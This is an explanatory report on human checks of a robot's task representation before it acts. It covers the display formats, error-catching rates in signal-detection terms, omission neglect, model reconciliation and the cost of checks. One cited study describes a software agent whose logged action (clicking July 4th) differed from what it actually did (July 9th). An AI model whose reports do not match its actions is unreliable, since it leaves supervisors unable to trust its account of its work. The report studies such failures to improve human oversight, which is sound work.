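# Human checks of a robot's task representation before it acts

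## What it means for a robot to show its view of a task before acting

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, through a body such as a robot arm or a vehicle. Some embodied agents show a person a summary of the task before acting. The summary may be a list of objects, a marked-up camera image or a sequence of steps, and the agent waits until the person approves or corrects it. Designers hope the person will notice any mistake in the summary before the agent acts on it.

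A summary of this kind is a task representation, meaning the agent's own description of what matters for a task, in a form a person can read. Roboticists often use "representation" more loosely. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) also include the numbers inside a neural network, which nobody can read. In their example, a robot carrying a mug of coffee may track how efficiently it moves, the angle of the mug and the distance from the user's belongings. A robot that ignores the angle can take a short path and still spill the coffee. They trace many failures in robot learning to such mismatches between what a person cares about and what the robot has learned to track. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, had already asked for interfaces that would present the robot's version of a task, as a simulated demonstration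 or in plain language, before the robot started work.

Such mismatches are hard to see in a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to RT-2, a network trained first on images and text and then on recordings of robot movements. Many of these networks produce movements from images with no readable step in between. In *HarnessPAI*, the Darwin Agent Team (2026) told one such model to pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin, and it did. When they put "not" in front of "between", the arm went to the same bowl, and a bystander would have learned of the error only when the arm started moving.

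General-purpose AI models can now steer robots too, but they often fail. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks, against 19.34% for the best trained robot policy. A check before the robot acts could catch failures that come from a wrong object or a wrong plan, but not those that come from clumsy movements, such as a grip that slips. The success rates don't show how many failures were of each kind.

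### Throwing away a drink

A table holds a can of drink, a brush and a drill, and a person tells a robot to throw away the drink. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* to test language-guided abstraction, a method in which a language model picks out what matters in a scene. Spot, the legged robot in the test, had to lift the drink, carry it to a set place and drop it into a recycling bin.

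The simplest thing to show the person is a list of objects. Software names everything in the camera image, such as a can, a brush and a drill, and a language model selects the names that matter for the task. For example, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a follow-up to the same method, prompts the model for the features in the scene that matter for throwing away the can. A good answer is a list with one entry, "can". If the list reads "can, drill", the person can object to the drill. But if there are two cans on the table, the list doesn't show which one the robot will take.

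A mask shows the person which objects the software has marked as relevant. It is an image that keeps the pixels of those objects and blanks out the rest, so the person would see one can on an empty background, without the brush or the drill. Peng and colleagues used the simplest version, which sets relevant pixels to one and all others to zero, leaving only a silhouette. The weakness of a mask is that it doesn't reveal omissions. If the software has overlooked a second can that also needs throwing away, the person will find out only by looking back at the table.

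Marks on the ordinary camera image avoid that problem because the whole table stays in view. The system in *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026) draws boxes around objects, points where the robot should make contact, and arrows for the intended motion. For the drink, it would draw a box around the can, a point on its side for the grip, and an arrow or path towards the bin. A viewer might notice that the path runs through the drill. However, boxes are coarser than masks. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a box around a book can include part of the table underneath. Similarly, a box around the can could include the handle of the brush.

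A symbolic plan gives the full order of events, which none of these displays does. It is a sequence or tree of named actions on named objects, here something like "go to table, pick up can, go to recycling bin, release can". Planning software builds such plans from each action's preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and its effects. Quartey gives the example of a robot that has to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach. The effect is that the robot holds the book, which is no longer on the table. The planner searches for an order in which each action makes the next one possible. If the robot in the drink example already had the brush in its gripper, a correct plan would start with putting the brush down.

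A computer can check a plan's preconditions by itself, and faster than a person can, but this check doesn't show whether the plan is for the right task. Quartey states that a plan can satisfy its formal specification even when the specification misstates the instruction. For example, "Pick up drill, go to recycling bin, release drill" meets every precondition even if the person didn't want the drill recycled.

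The richest display is a simulated preview, in which a digital copy of the robot carries out the plan on a digital copy of the table. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated physics in its preview, so a user can see whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off the side. Such a preview would also show whether the can drops into the recycling bin and whether the arm's elbow knocks the drill to the floor on the way. A preview takes longer to watch than a one-word list takes to read, and it repeats any error in the digital copy, such as leaving out a can that the camera missed.

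### Where the person comes in

A checkpoint is a point before action at which a person can approve, edit or reject the task representation. In the drink example, a camera records the table, and perception software finds and names the objects. The system uses those names to build the representation, for example a list and then a mask. The checkpoint comes next, before the representation goes to the policy, which chooses the movements that the motors carry out.

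Errors made before the checkpoint can show up in the display. Spot's failures in the tests by Peng and colleagues came mostly from captioning, where the software had found an object but could not describe it well. A person reading the list could have noticed the missing or odd name. Errors made after the checkpoint, in the policy or the motors, cannot show up there. Whether deleting an object from the list hides it from the policy depends on what else the policy receives. In the main version of the system by Peng and colleagues, the policy received only the mask, so deleting the drill from the list also removed it from the policy's input. In another version, the policy also received the original image, so a deleted object was still available to it.

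Checking a robot's plan before it acts differs from watching it move and from inspecting the finished job, but one robot can have all three kinds of check. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm with a knife. Before each cut, a screen shows the planned line, which a worker can drag to a new position, and the arm waits for approval. This is the only check in which a person judges the plan. During the cut, an overhead camera stops the arm if a hand comes near, and a force sensor stops it if the knife meets something harder than meat. After the cut, the robot photographs the meat again and measures how far it has shifted, because a knife that hits bone tends to drag the piece along.

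In the drink example, a person watching the arm could press a stop button when it veers towards the drill, but they would have to watch closely throughout the movement and react quickly. A person who looks into the bin afterwards needs to do neither, but by then the drill is in it. Both checks can catch problems that no advance display shows, such as a can slipping from the gripper. Checks before, during and after the action are harder to separate in long jobs. The system by Tan and colleagues draws a new sketch for each part of a task, so a person could look at the sketch for the trip to the bin after seeing how the lift went.

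At the checkpoint, the person can approve the robot's view of the task, reject it or edit it. Approval lets the robot go ahead. Rejection stops it, after which the person may reword the instruction or carry the can to the bin themselves. Editing can take the most forms. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues added and removed entries in a list that the language model had already filled in. Users of SHRIMP can reorder steps, change a numerical position or rewrite the request in words.

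Edits made in words can introduce new errors. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (2025), participants asked for changes to a robot's plan for a cleaning task, and a language model revised it. They all ended up with a workable plan, after 2.4 rounds on average. But 4 of the 24 requests left them only partly satisfied, because the model made only some of the changes or added others that nobody asked for. People therefore need to reread an edited plan. They can also introduce errors themselves, for instance by removing the can from a correct list.

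### Why designers want a checkpoint

Designers most readily justify showing the robot's view first by noting that physical actions can be hard to undo. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that mixes the wrong reagent, which can't be unmixed by restoring an earlier version of the software. It recommends verifying the step and settling any doubt while correction is still possible. How much this matters depends on the task. If a robot puts an unopened can in a recycling bin by mistake, someone can take it out, so a check beforehand saves only a little annoyance. A check matters more if the robot will empty the can first, because the contents can't be recovered.

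Designers also argue for showing the robot's view of a task because people can read it. A list such as "can, drill" is easy to understand, while nobody can read an intention from the 7 billion parameters of OpenVLA, one of the vision-language-action models that Guan and colleagues describe. Tan and colleagues make the same argument for their sketches, which people can read, approve or modify before the robot acts. But the list is short because it leaves out nearly everything, so a person checking it may miss errors in what was omitted.

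Correcting the robot's view of a task at the checkpoint takes a few seconds and happens before any harm. Quartey presents inspection as a way to find errors before the planner acts on them, and his system accepts a user's correction. But the translation tests he reports measure only the accuracy of the system's first output, before any user correction, so they cannot show how often a person would have noticed an error.

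### Do people find the errors?

Every argument for a checkpoint depends on people finding the errors that the display should reveal. To test whether they do, experimenters have to show people displays with known errors and count how many people reject or correct the displays, but many studies of robot displays measure something else.

In SHRIMP, Schroder and colleagues had 35 people plan kitchen tasks with three versions of the interface, all of which included the simulation. One version hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people open, step through and edit every part. Compared with the hidden plan, the full version raised ratings of perceived control from 3.15 to 3.50 and of transparency from 4.34 to 4.77, but task success did not differ significantly between versions. The full version also felt like more work than the one that showed only the main steps. The success score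 does not measure how many errors people caught, since a participant can reach a good result by trying again until the simulation looks right.

Other studies measured only people's opinions, their speed, or how well the robot's policies performed. Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 robotics and meat-processing experts, who preferred the cutting robot to standard equipment. Peng and colleagues timed 18 people and found that correcting a prefilled list took much less time than writing one from scratch. They also measured how well the resulting policies performed. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more, but this would be equally true if the explanations were wrong and nobody had noticed. The systematic review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered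 Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that most studies of trust in robots rely on questions the researchers wrote themselves, often a single rating.

Approval speed, trust and display ratings can help show whether people will use a checkpoint, but they are poor measures of whether people find errors and may even be misleading. A quick approval can mean that the display was clear or that the person did not read it. High trust can go with automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or to overlook what it fails to flag. A person could approve a list of items to recycle that reads "can, drill" and rate the display as clear and pleasant to use, yet fail to notice that the drill should not be on the list.

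## What must go right for a check to prevent an error

Suppose the robot's list for throwing away the drink reads "can, drill". A checkpoint keeps the drill out of the recycling bin only if four things happen. The display has to show the error, which it does here because "drill" is on the list. The person has to notice it. They have to reject the list or repair it correctly, by deleting "drill" and leaving "can". Finally, the robot has to act on the correction.

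Some displays don't show the information a person needs to spot an error, so the check fails at the first step. Chakraborti and Sreedharan, in *Projection-Aware Task Planning and Execution for Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, describe a robot that stacks lettered blocks into words while a person in a mixed-reality headset sees markers on the blocks. The markers can show which blocks the robot will pick up, but not in what order. A plan to spell RAT would therefore produce the same markers as a plan to spell ART, so even a very careful viewer could not tell the two plans apart before the robot starts.

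A check can also fail at the last step, when the system's action doesn't match what it showed the person. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise software agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. One agent logged that it had clicked July 4th as a start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Robots can have the same fault, since some policies can still detect an object after the person has deleted it from the list.

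The chance that a checkpoint prevents an error is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the step before it succeeded:

P(prevented) = P(visible) × P(noticed, if visible) × P(repaired, if noticed) × P(acted on, if repaired)

If the display reveals 80% of errors, people notice half of those, they repair 80% of what they notice, and the robot acts on 90% of the repairs, the check prevents about 29% of errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). The other 71% go ahead, although none of the four rates looks very low by itself. Having the robot act on every repair would raise the share prevented only to 32%, while getting people to notice every visible error would double it to about 58%. Even then, the check would not prevent the 20% of errors that the display doesn't reveal.

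*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a payment review process for US food-aid agencies that has the same limit. Software flags suspect cases and reviewers correct them, so even if the software flags every error it can detect, the types of error it can't detect remain.

This is a simple model, and the four values above are invented for illustration. It leaves out people who reject a wrong list for a mistaken reason or introduce errors into a correct one. It also treats the rates as fixed, although changing one can change another. For example, a more detailed display makes more errors visible but gives people more to read, so they may notice a smaller share of those errors.

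Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar chain for human oversight of AI in general, but don't multiply the probabilities of its steps. They split noticing into detecting a cue and interpreting it correctly. Someone might see "drill" on the list, for example, but wrongly assume that the robot needs it as a tool. They also ask whether the person has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether an intervention is available that would work. A worker might spot a bad plan, for instance, but not have permission to stop the robot.

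### Catching errors without rejecting good plans

A fair test of a checkpoint needs to measure two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong representations that people notice and do not approve. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct representations that they reject or change for the worse. The second rate is needed because a person who rejected every representation would never let a wrong one through, but the robot would never do any work.

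Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains how catching errors is connected to rejecting good representations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study people who look for errors in AI output. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong representations from right ones, from their threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before they object. A person with a lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good representations. Only better sensitivity can improve one of these rates without worsening the other.

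*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas, here with the names changed to suit a checkpoint:

sensitivity d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

threshold c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person is guessing. A positive threshold means they lean towards approving.

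Suppose a person checks 1,000 task representations, 5% of which are wrong, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. They catch 30 of the 50 wrong representations and approve the other 20. They also reject 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 24% of their 125 rejections are right. The check still does some good, because 2.3% of the representations they approve are wrong, down from 5% before the check.

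This person's sensitivity is about 1.5 and their threshold about 0.5. If their threshold fell to 0 and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would object more readily and catch 39 of the 50 errors. They would also reject about 210 correct representations, and only 16% of their rejections would be right.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such results. The person in the example judges 885 of the 1,000 representations correctly, but someone who approved everything without looking would judge 950 correctly and catch no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance that report only accuracy, or how often people agree with the AI, can't show whether a design has changed people's threshold.

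Sensitivity is also hard to measure in experiments with only a few seeded errors, which are mistakes that experimenters plant to see how many of them participants catch. If there are two errors and a participant finds both, the catch rate is 100% and the formula for sensitivity gives an infinite result. The usual fix adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which turns two out of two into 83%. This fix is reasonable, but two errors are still very little evidence of how one person would do on the next fifty.

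### When errors become rare

As robots improve, a person whose catch rate and false-rejection rate stay the same will be right less often when they object. The table shows this effect for 1,000 tasks.

| Representations that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct representations rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
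| 1% | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% |

In practice people don't keep the same threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a baggage scan or a tumour in a medical image. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Individual experiments have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer. The threshold rose more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Someone who approves a robot's plans and repeatedly watches the task go well may similarly learn that there is usually nothing to find.

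These studies had people search for objects in pictures. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Most of the rare-target conditions fell between 2% and 5%, close to the worked example, and expertise made no reliable difference. If the person in the example raised their threshold until they rejected only 2% of correct representations, their catch rate would drop to about 30%. In 1,000 tasks with errors in 1% of them, they would annoy people far less, because they would reject 20 good representations instead of 99, but they would miss seven of the ten errors.

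Adding more checkers may not help, because a majority vote misses any error that most of the checkers miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments reduced mistakes in most conditions. But in one condition where only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling did not lower the miss rate.

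A higher threshold for rare errors is not simply carelessness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the rule for the threshold with the best expected result. A person should object when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong representation as from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes if right ÷ stakes if wrong)

If the representation is right, the stakes are the benefit of approving it plus the loss from rejecting it by mistake. If it is wrong, they are the benefit of catching the error plus the loss from missing it. With 5% of representations wrong and equal stakes, β, the threshold for objecting, is 19, so the person should object only to something glaring. With 1% wrong, β is 99, but it falls to 1 if the stakes of a wrong representation are 99 times as high. With an unopened can, the stakes are about equal,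 so it is sensible for the checker to be relaxed. A threshold that has drifted upwards through habit is dangerous where a mistake can't be undone.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people decide whether to accept an AI's advice. In that model, when the AI is more accurate than the person, being readier to accept its advice improves answers on average. But a checkpoint is meant to stop the exceptions, where the AI is wrong.

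### Errors of omission

A person reading the list can question a wrong entry, such as "drill". A missing entry is harder to catch because everything on the list may be correct, as when there are two cans to throw away and the list has only one. To find the error, the person has to work out the right list in their head or check whether each unlisted object on the table belongs on it. With three entries on the list and twenty objects on the table, the second method means checking seventeen more objects, most of them irrelevant.

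*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes omission neglect, the difficulty people have in noticing that important information is missing. Its four experiments were about choosing consumer products, so they don't measure how often people would notice missing information on a robot's display. The difficulty seems likely to carry over, though, because a shopper reading a product description and a person reading a robot's list both judge the information they are given.

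Omissions can also make the display inadequate. A person who sees only the list and not the table cannot tell that a can is missing from the list, however carefully they check. Also listing what the robot plans to ignore could reduce the problem, because the person could spot a wrong entry such as "Ignore: second can." This works only for objects that the perception software has found, so a can hidden behind the drill would appear on neither list.

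Plans have omissions too, such as a missing step. An automatic precondition check can find many of these if someone has written down the preconditions. To notice the omission, a person has to know that the step was necessary.

### Plans that look right and are impossible

People judge a robot's plan by their own idea of what the robot can do. A plan that needs two hands looks fine to someone with two hands, even if the robot has only one arm. Researchers in automated planning have formalized this as model reconciliation.

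*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Its plan for carrying a block is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know this requirement expects a plan without the tuck. If they think the tuck is a waste of time and leave it out, the robot may topple over.

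The account uses two models, one that the robot plans with and one that the person has in mind. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if it can't reach the goal. The robot's plan has the lowest cost in its own model, but in the person's model it has an unnecessary step. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that brings the plan's cost closer to the lowest possible in that model. A complete explanation makes the plan's cost the lowest, and the best complete explanation makes the fewest changes. For Fetch, the only change needed is to add that moving requires a tucked arm.

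At a checkpoint, the mismatch can cause errors in both directions. A correct plan can look wasteful or even unworkable, as *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) points out, so the person may wrongly reject it or make a harmful edit. Approving a bad plan is the worse error. If faulty software produced the short plan for Fetch, with no tuck, the plan would match the person's expectations exactly, and they would have no reason to object. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) notes that when robots choose plans to suit human expectations, the person's model may call for something the robot cannot do.

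Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each saw 12 maps, which might be out of date because rubble had blocked some paths and opened others, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They could give up a few points for an explanation that corrected their map. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly.

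Players faced a heavy penalty for accepting an impossible route, but every route in the game was possible, so the study doesn't show whether people would catch a bad plan. It does show that the robot had to take worse routes to avoid explanations altogether. On average, its preferred routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Routes chosen to look right on the uncorrected map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of those routes about a third of the time.

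The weakness of model reconciliation as a checkpoint is that it treats the robot's model as correct and uses it to change the person's. If rubble has fallen since the robot last looked, an explanation based on its old map could lead a commander to drop a justified objection. The 2017 paper notes that the person might instead correct the robot's model in further dialogue, but its method only computes changes to the person's model.

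### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and so does sorting out false rejections. In the example of 1,000 tasks, suppose that reading a list takes 5 seconds and sorting out a false rejection takes a minute. The checks then take 5,000 seconds and the 95 false rejections another 5,700, or about six minutes for each of the 30 errors caught. The check saves time overall if an average error would take up more than six minutes of somebody's time. If only 1% of representations are wrong, the time spent rises to about half an hour per error caught. Cleaning a spilled drink out of a laptop might take that long, but retrieving a can from the wrong bin doesn't.

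On long tasks, someone must also decide how often to stop for a check. Zhou and colleagues modelled this decision for software agents. In their model, the user looks at the result so far and, if it is wrong, goes through the steps since the last check until they find the first error, then corrects it. The agent repeats everything from that point. The model weights the time these activities take by the probability that each step succeeds, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

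In Zhou and colleagues' image-editing task, the agent takes 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and each step succeeds 91% of the time. If the agent makes a mistake in the first four steps and the user finds it only at the end, the agent also has to repeat the last eight steps, which wastes 80 seconds. The chance of such a mistake is about 31%, so a check after step four saves about 25 seconds on average and is well worth doing if it takes 10 seconds. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the same check would save only about 3 seconds and would not be worth doing. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a 16-step version, where the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70% or lower, but only one at the end when it is 99%.

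Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when the model scheduled checks along the way, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The time saved came mainly from tasks with early errors, which were about 29% shorter. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checks along the way.

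The model assumes that a user who checks always recognises an error. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of those trials, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find where. A user who misses errors spends the same time on each check but prevents fewer errors.

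The larger difficulty for robots is that the model accounts only for time and assumes the agent can always redo a step. Its checks also come after the steps they cover. A single check at the end suits a reliable shopping agent, because the user can still empty the cart, but it comes too late for a robot that pours a drink down the sink. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. But errors will be rarest at those checks, and people will be most inclined to approve.

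## Systems that show objects, masks, marks or plans

How easily a person can correct a robot depends on how the software builds its display and what it does with a correction. Both are easy to follow in language-guided abstraction, the method behind the drink example. Peng and colleagues designed it mainly to help robots learn tasks from fewer demonstrations, and made human checking optional.

### From a scene to a list to a mask

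As in the drink example, the software lists the objects in the scene, a language model selects the relevant ones, and the selection becomes a mask. In the simulated tests, GPT-4 made the selection by answering a separate yes-or-no question about each type of object and each colour, such as "Given this command, could the target be a bowl?" or "Could it be wooden?" The researchers then trained a policy on masks paired with a demonstrator's movements, so that it learned to make similar movements when given a similar mask.

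In symbols, training looks for the policy π that minimises the average of

‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

Here, s is the camera image, ℓ is the command, f is the process that turns them into a mask, and a is the demonstrator's action. The expression measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. The policy receives the command only through the mask. "Throw away the drink" and "bring me the drink" would both produce a can-shaped mask, so only the demonstrations determine what the robot does with the can. Someone checking the mask could not tell which task the robot was about to start.

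Policies trained on images with irrelevant objects masked out succeeded more often than policies trained on the whole image. They also performed better when the target changed colour or a stray object appeared. A version that received the selected features only as text did worse than the versions with masks.

Peng and colleagues also tested a version with a human editor, using 18 people from the MIT area. For nine commands, such as "Bring me the red heart", participants specified which of 29 types of object the target could be and which of 81 colours and textures it could have. Each participant wrote some lists from scratch and edited others that GPT-4 had filled in, with half starting with each method. Editing was much faster, but the policies trained on edited lists performed only about as well as those trained on GPT-4's unedited lists.

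Perhaps GPT-4's lists had few errors that mattered, or perhaps participants left the errors in. The researchers did not count how many errors people caught, so we can't tell which. The lists did contain some errors. For "Bring me a vowel that has multiple colors on it", GPT-4 listed 59 colours and textures, including plain yellow, dark green and dark yellow. It also left out the red swirl, although every swirl is multicoloured in the researchers' answer key. Comparing the edited lists with the originals would show whether people noticed either kind of mistake. The answer key would need checking too, because it omits T from the consonants. GPT-4's list includes T, so a participant who rightly kept it would appear to have missed an error.

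The participants' job also differed from a check just before a robot acts, when a person approves a list for the table in front of them. The participants defined what could count as a target in a set of training examples, so an error they missed would affect everything the policy learned, not just one task.

The simulator supplied the correct outline and name of every object, so participants never saw a perception error. On the real Spot robot, most of the failures came from captioning, which happens before there is a list to check. If the software has no usable name for a can, the can will be missing from the list. A person could notice this and add "can", but the robot may still be unable to act on the correction, because nothing in the image has that label.

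### Pointing instead of naming

By pointing, a person can identify an object that the software can't name. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model that accepts a point, a box or a path marked on the camera image. Before the robot moves, the model writes out its subtasks, then boxes and contact points for the relevant objects, then a rough path for the gripper. A separate module turns this reasoning into movements. The person can add a mark at the start, or partway through if something goes wrong, and the model writes its reasoning with the mark as an extra input. Because the person doesn't edit the reasoning directly, they have to check the new version to see whether the mark had the intended effect.

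The researchers tested the marks in simulated scenes where even a detailed instruction often failed. Some scenes contained objects unlike those in the training data, and others contained several similar objects. The table gives the success rates.

| Scene | Instruction only | With a point | With a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 27.8% | 40.9% | 56.9% |
| Several similar objects | 37.5% | 54.2% | 43.7% |

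Boxes helped most when the model had trouble recognising the object. Points helped most among similar objects, probably because a box can include part of a neighbouring object. When the similar objects differed in colour, a box lowered success from 45.8% to 41.6%.

The simulator, not a person, generated these marks from the true positions of the objects, so the results show what happens after someone has noticed the problem and marked the right object accurately. Even then, the robot failed in 43% of attempts when a box marked an unfamiliar object, and in 46% when a point marked the target among similar objects. Some of those failures may have been bad grips on the right object, which marking the target would not prevent.

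Paths raised success only slightly, from 27.8% to 30.5%, on tasks with obstacles or a restricted route. This was a weak test because each path was a straight line from the gripper to the centre of the target, which does little to help a robot get round an obstacle. On a real robot arm, points helped most with unfamiliar objects and with several identical ones.

Fixed fields for the reasoning also improved performance. On four standard simulated tasks, the full model succeeded in 81.2% of attempts. Success fell to 78.1% without the path, 68.8% without the subtasks and 66.7% without the boxes and contact points. It was lowest, at 65.6%, when the model reasoned in free-form text. Fixed fields suit human checks too, because a person can find the box for the can more quickly in a fixed field than in a paragraph. These success rates do not establish whether the robot's movements follow what the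 fields show.

### How much a perfect correction could add

In *RoboInter*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 230,000 recordings of robot tasks with more than ten kinds of readable description, including subtasks, boxes, contact points and paths. In one of their designs, a planner network produces the descriptions and a separate executor network turns them into movements. They also ran the executor with the correct labels in place of the planner's descriptions. No people took part in this test, but the correct labels can stand in for a person who fixes every mistake.

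They scored each version by how closely its predicted movements matched the recorded ones, without moving a robot. The score was 0.309 with no descriptions, 0.354 with the planner's descriptions and 0.386 with the correct ones. The planner's descriptions gave about three-fifths of the gain that correct ones gave, so correcting them perfectly could add only 0.032.

Correcting some descriptions helps more than correcting others. Correct subtasks alone raised the score from 0.309 to 0.315. A correct box around the object raised it to 0.322, and a correct box around the place to grip raised it to 0.332. Adding the path to all the other descriptions raised it most, from 0.344 to 0.386. However, this gain overstates the value of paths, because the path labels came from the same recorded movements that the score uses as its standard, so supplying a correct path almost supplies the answer.

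The planners made plenty of mistakes for a person to correct. Li and colleagues counted a box as right if the area it shared with the true box was more than a tenth of the total area the two covered. Even by this lenient standard, their three planners found the right object in only 75% to 83% of cases and the right place to grip in 35% to 46%. When errors are this common, a person has less reason to slip into approving everything. Wrong grips are harder to spot than wrong objects, because judging a grip takes some knowledge of the gripper, while anyone can see that a box is around the drill instead of the can.

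On a real arm, writing out the descriptions brought little direct benefit. With unfamiliar objects or layouts, the version that wrote them succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts, compared with 35 of 60 for a version that had the same pretraining but wrote nothing out. Under familiar conditions, the version that wrote descriptions did worse, with 41 successes against 46. The main reason for this robot to write readable descriptions is therefore what people can do with them.

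### Displays that change while the robot moves

Readable descriptions also slow a robot down. In tests by Li and colleagues, producing a movement took about 2.2 seconds with a written description and 0.13 seconds without one. They cut the longer time to 0.39 seconds, partly by reusing descriptions that change slowly, such as the current subtask. A two-second delay hardly matters for a single check before the robot starts, but the delays add up if the robot has to write a new description many times during a movement.

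MolmoAct (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) first estimates how far away everything in the scene is, then plots a path of up to five points for the gripper, and then chooses a movement. It repeats this process at every step, so a person who approves the path before the robot starts has approved only the first path. The model plots later paths from new camera images, and nothing requires them to follow the path that the person saw.

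A path that the person draws has more influence. The software can lay it over the camera image at every step, and the model then chooses its movements from the marked image without plotting its own path. In a test with 10 participants, steering by drawn paths succeeded 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more than steering by open-ended instructions in words. So drawing seems a good way to make corrections, but the test didn't measure whether people would notice that the model's own path was wrong.

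Paths of this kind are two-dimensional, so a line that crosses the drill on its way to the recycling bin could mean that the gripper will hit the drill or pass well above it. Ling and colleagues report the same limitation in their system and suggest extending both the reasoning and the marks to three dimensions.

*MolmoAct2*, the successor to MolmoAct, puts more weight on speed. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that written-out reasoning made robots too slow to react to their surroundings, because a model might have to produce hundreds of tokens, the units in which it writes, before a single movement. MolmoAct2's "Think" version writes out an estimate of depth and updates it only where the scene has changed. A person could see from the depth map that the software has misjudged the distance to the can, but not which object the robot will pick up or where it will take it.

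Guan and colleagues describe other fast designs, in which a robot has a large, slow network that reasons and a small, fast one that produces the movements. The slow network usually passes its conclusions on as a set of numbers rather than as words or marks, so a person has nothing to read.

### Plans that people edit in plain language

A behaviour tree is a symbolic plan in which the upper branches decide which action runs next and each action signals whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* describes a system that builds such a tree from one video of a person doing the task. The software tracks the person's hand and the objects, finds the moments when the hand slows or changes direction, and records where the objects are relative to each other. It then converts these measurements from numbers into words, such as "plate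 center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and says aloud what should change. GPT-4o rewrites the tree, and the software turns the final version back into numbers for the robot.

The words made some perception errors easy to see. In a pouring task, the cameras wrongly placed a jug's spout below the rim of a glass, and the label in the tree was "below". When the robot carried out this plan, the jug hit the glass. After a researcher asked the system to pour without touching the glass, GPT-4o changed the label to "above" and the robot poured successfully. In a cleaning task, several labels were "above" or "below" when they should have been "touching". The robot lifted its sponge off the tray at one point and pressed down with more than 60 newtons, roughly the weight of 6 kilograms, at another. The researcher was working on plans that had already failed, so these cases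 don't show that a newcomer would spot the wrong label in advance.

The words also hide small errors. "Above" covers any height more than a centimetre over the reference point, and the software rounds angles to the nearest 45 degrees. A jug tilted 20 degrees too far could have the same label as one tilted correctly. The trees also lacked condition checks, such as checking that the glass was there.

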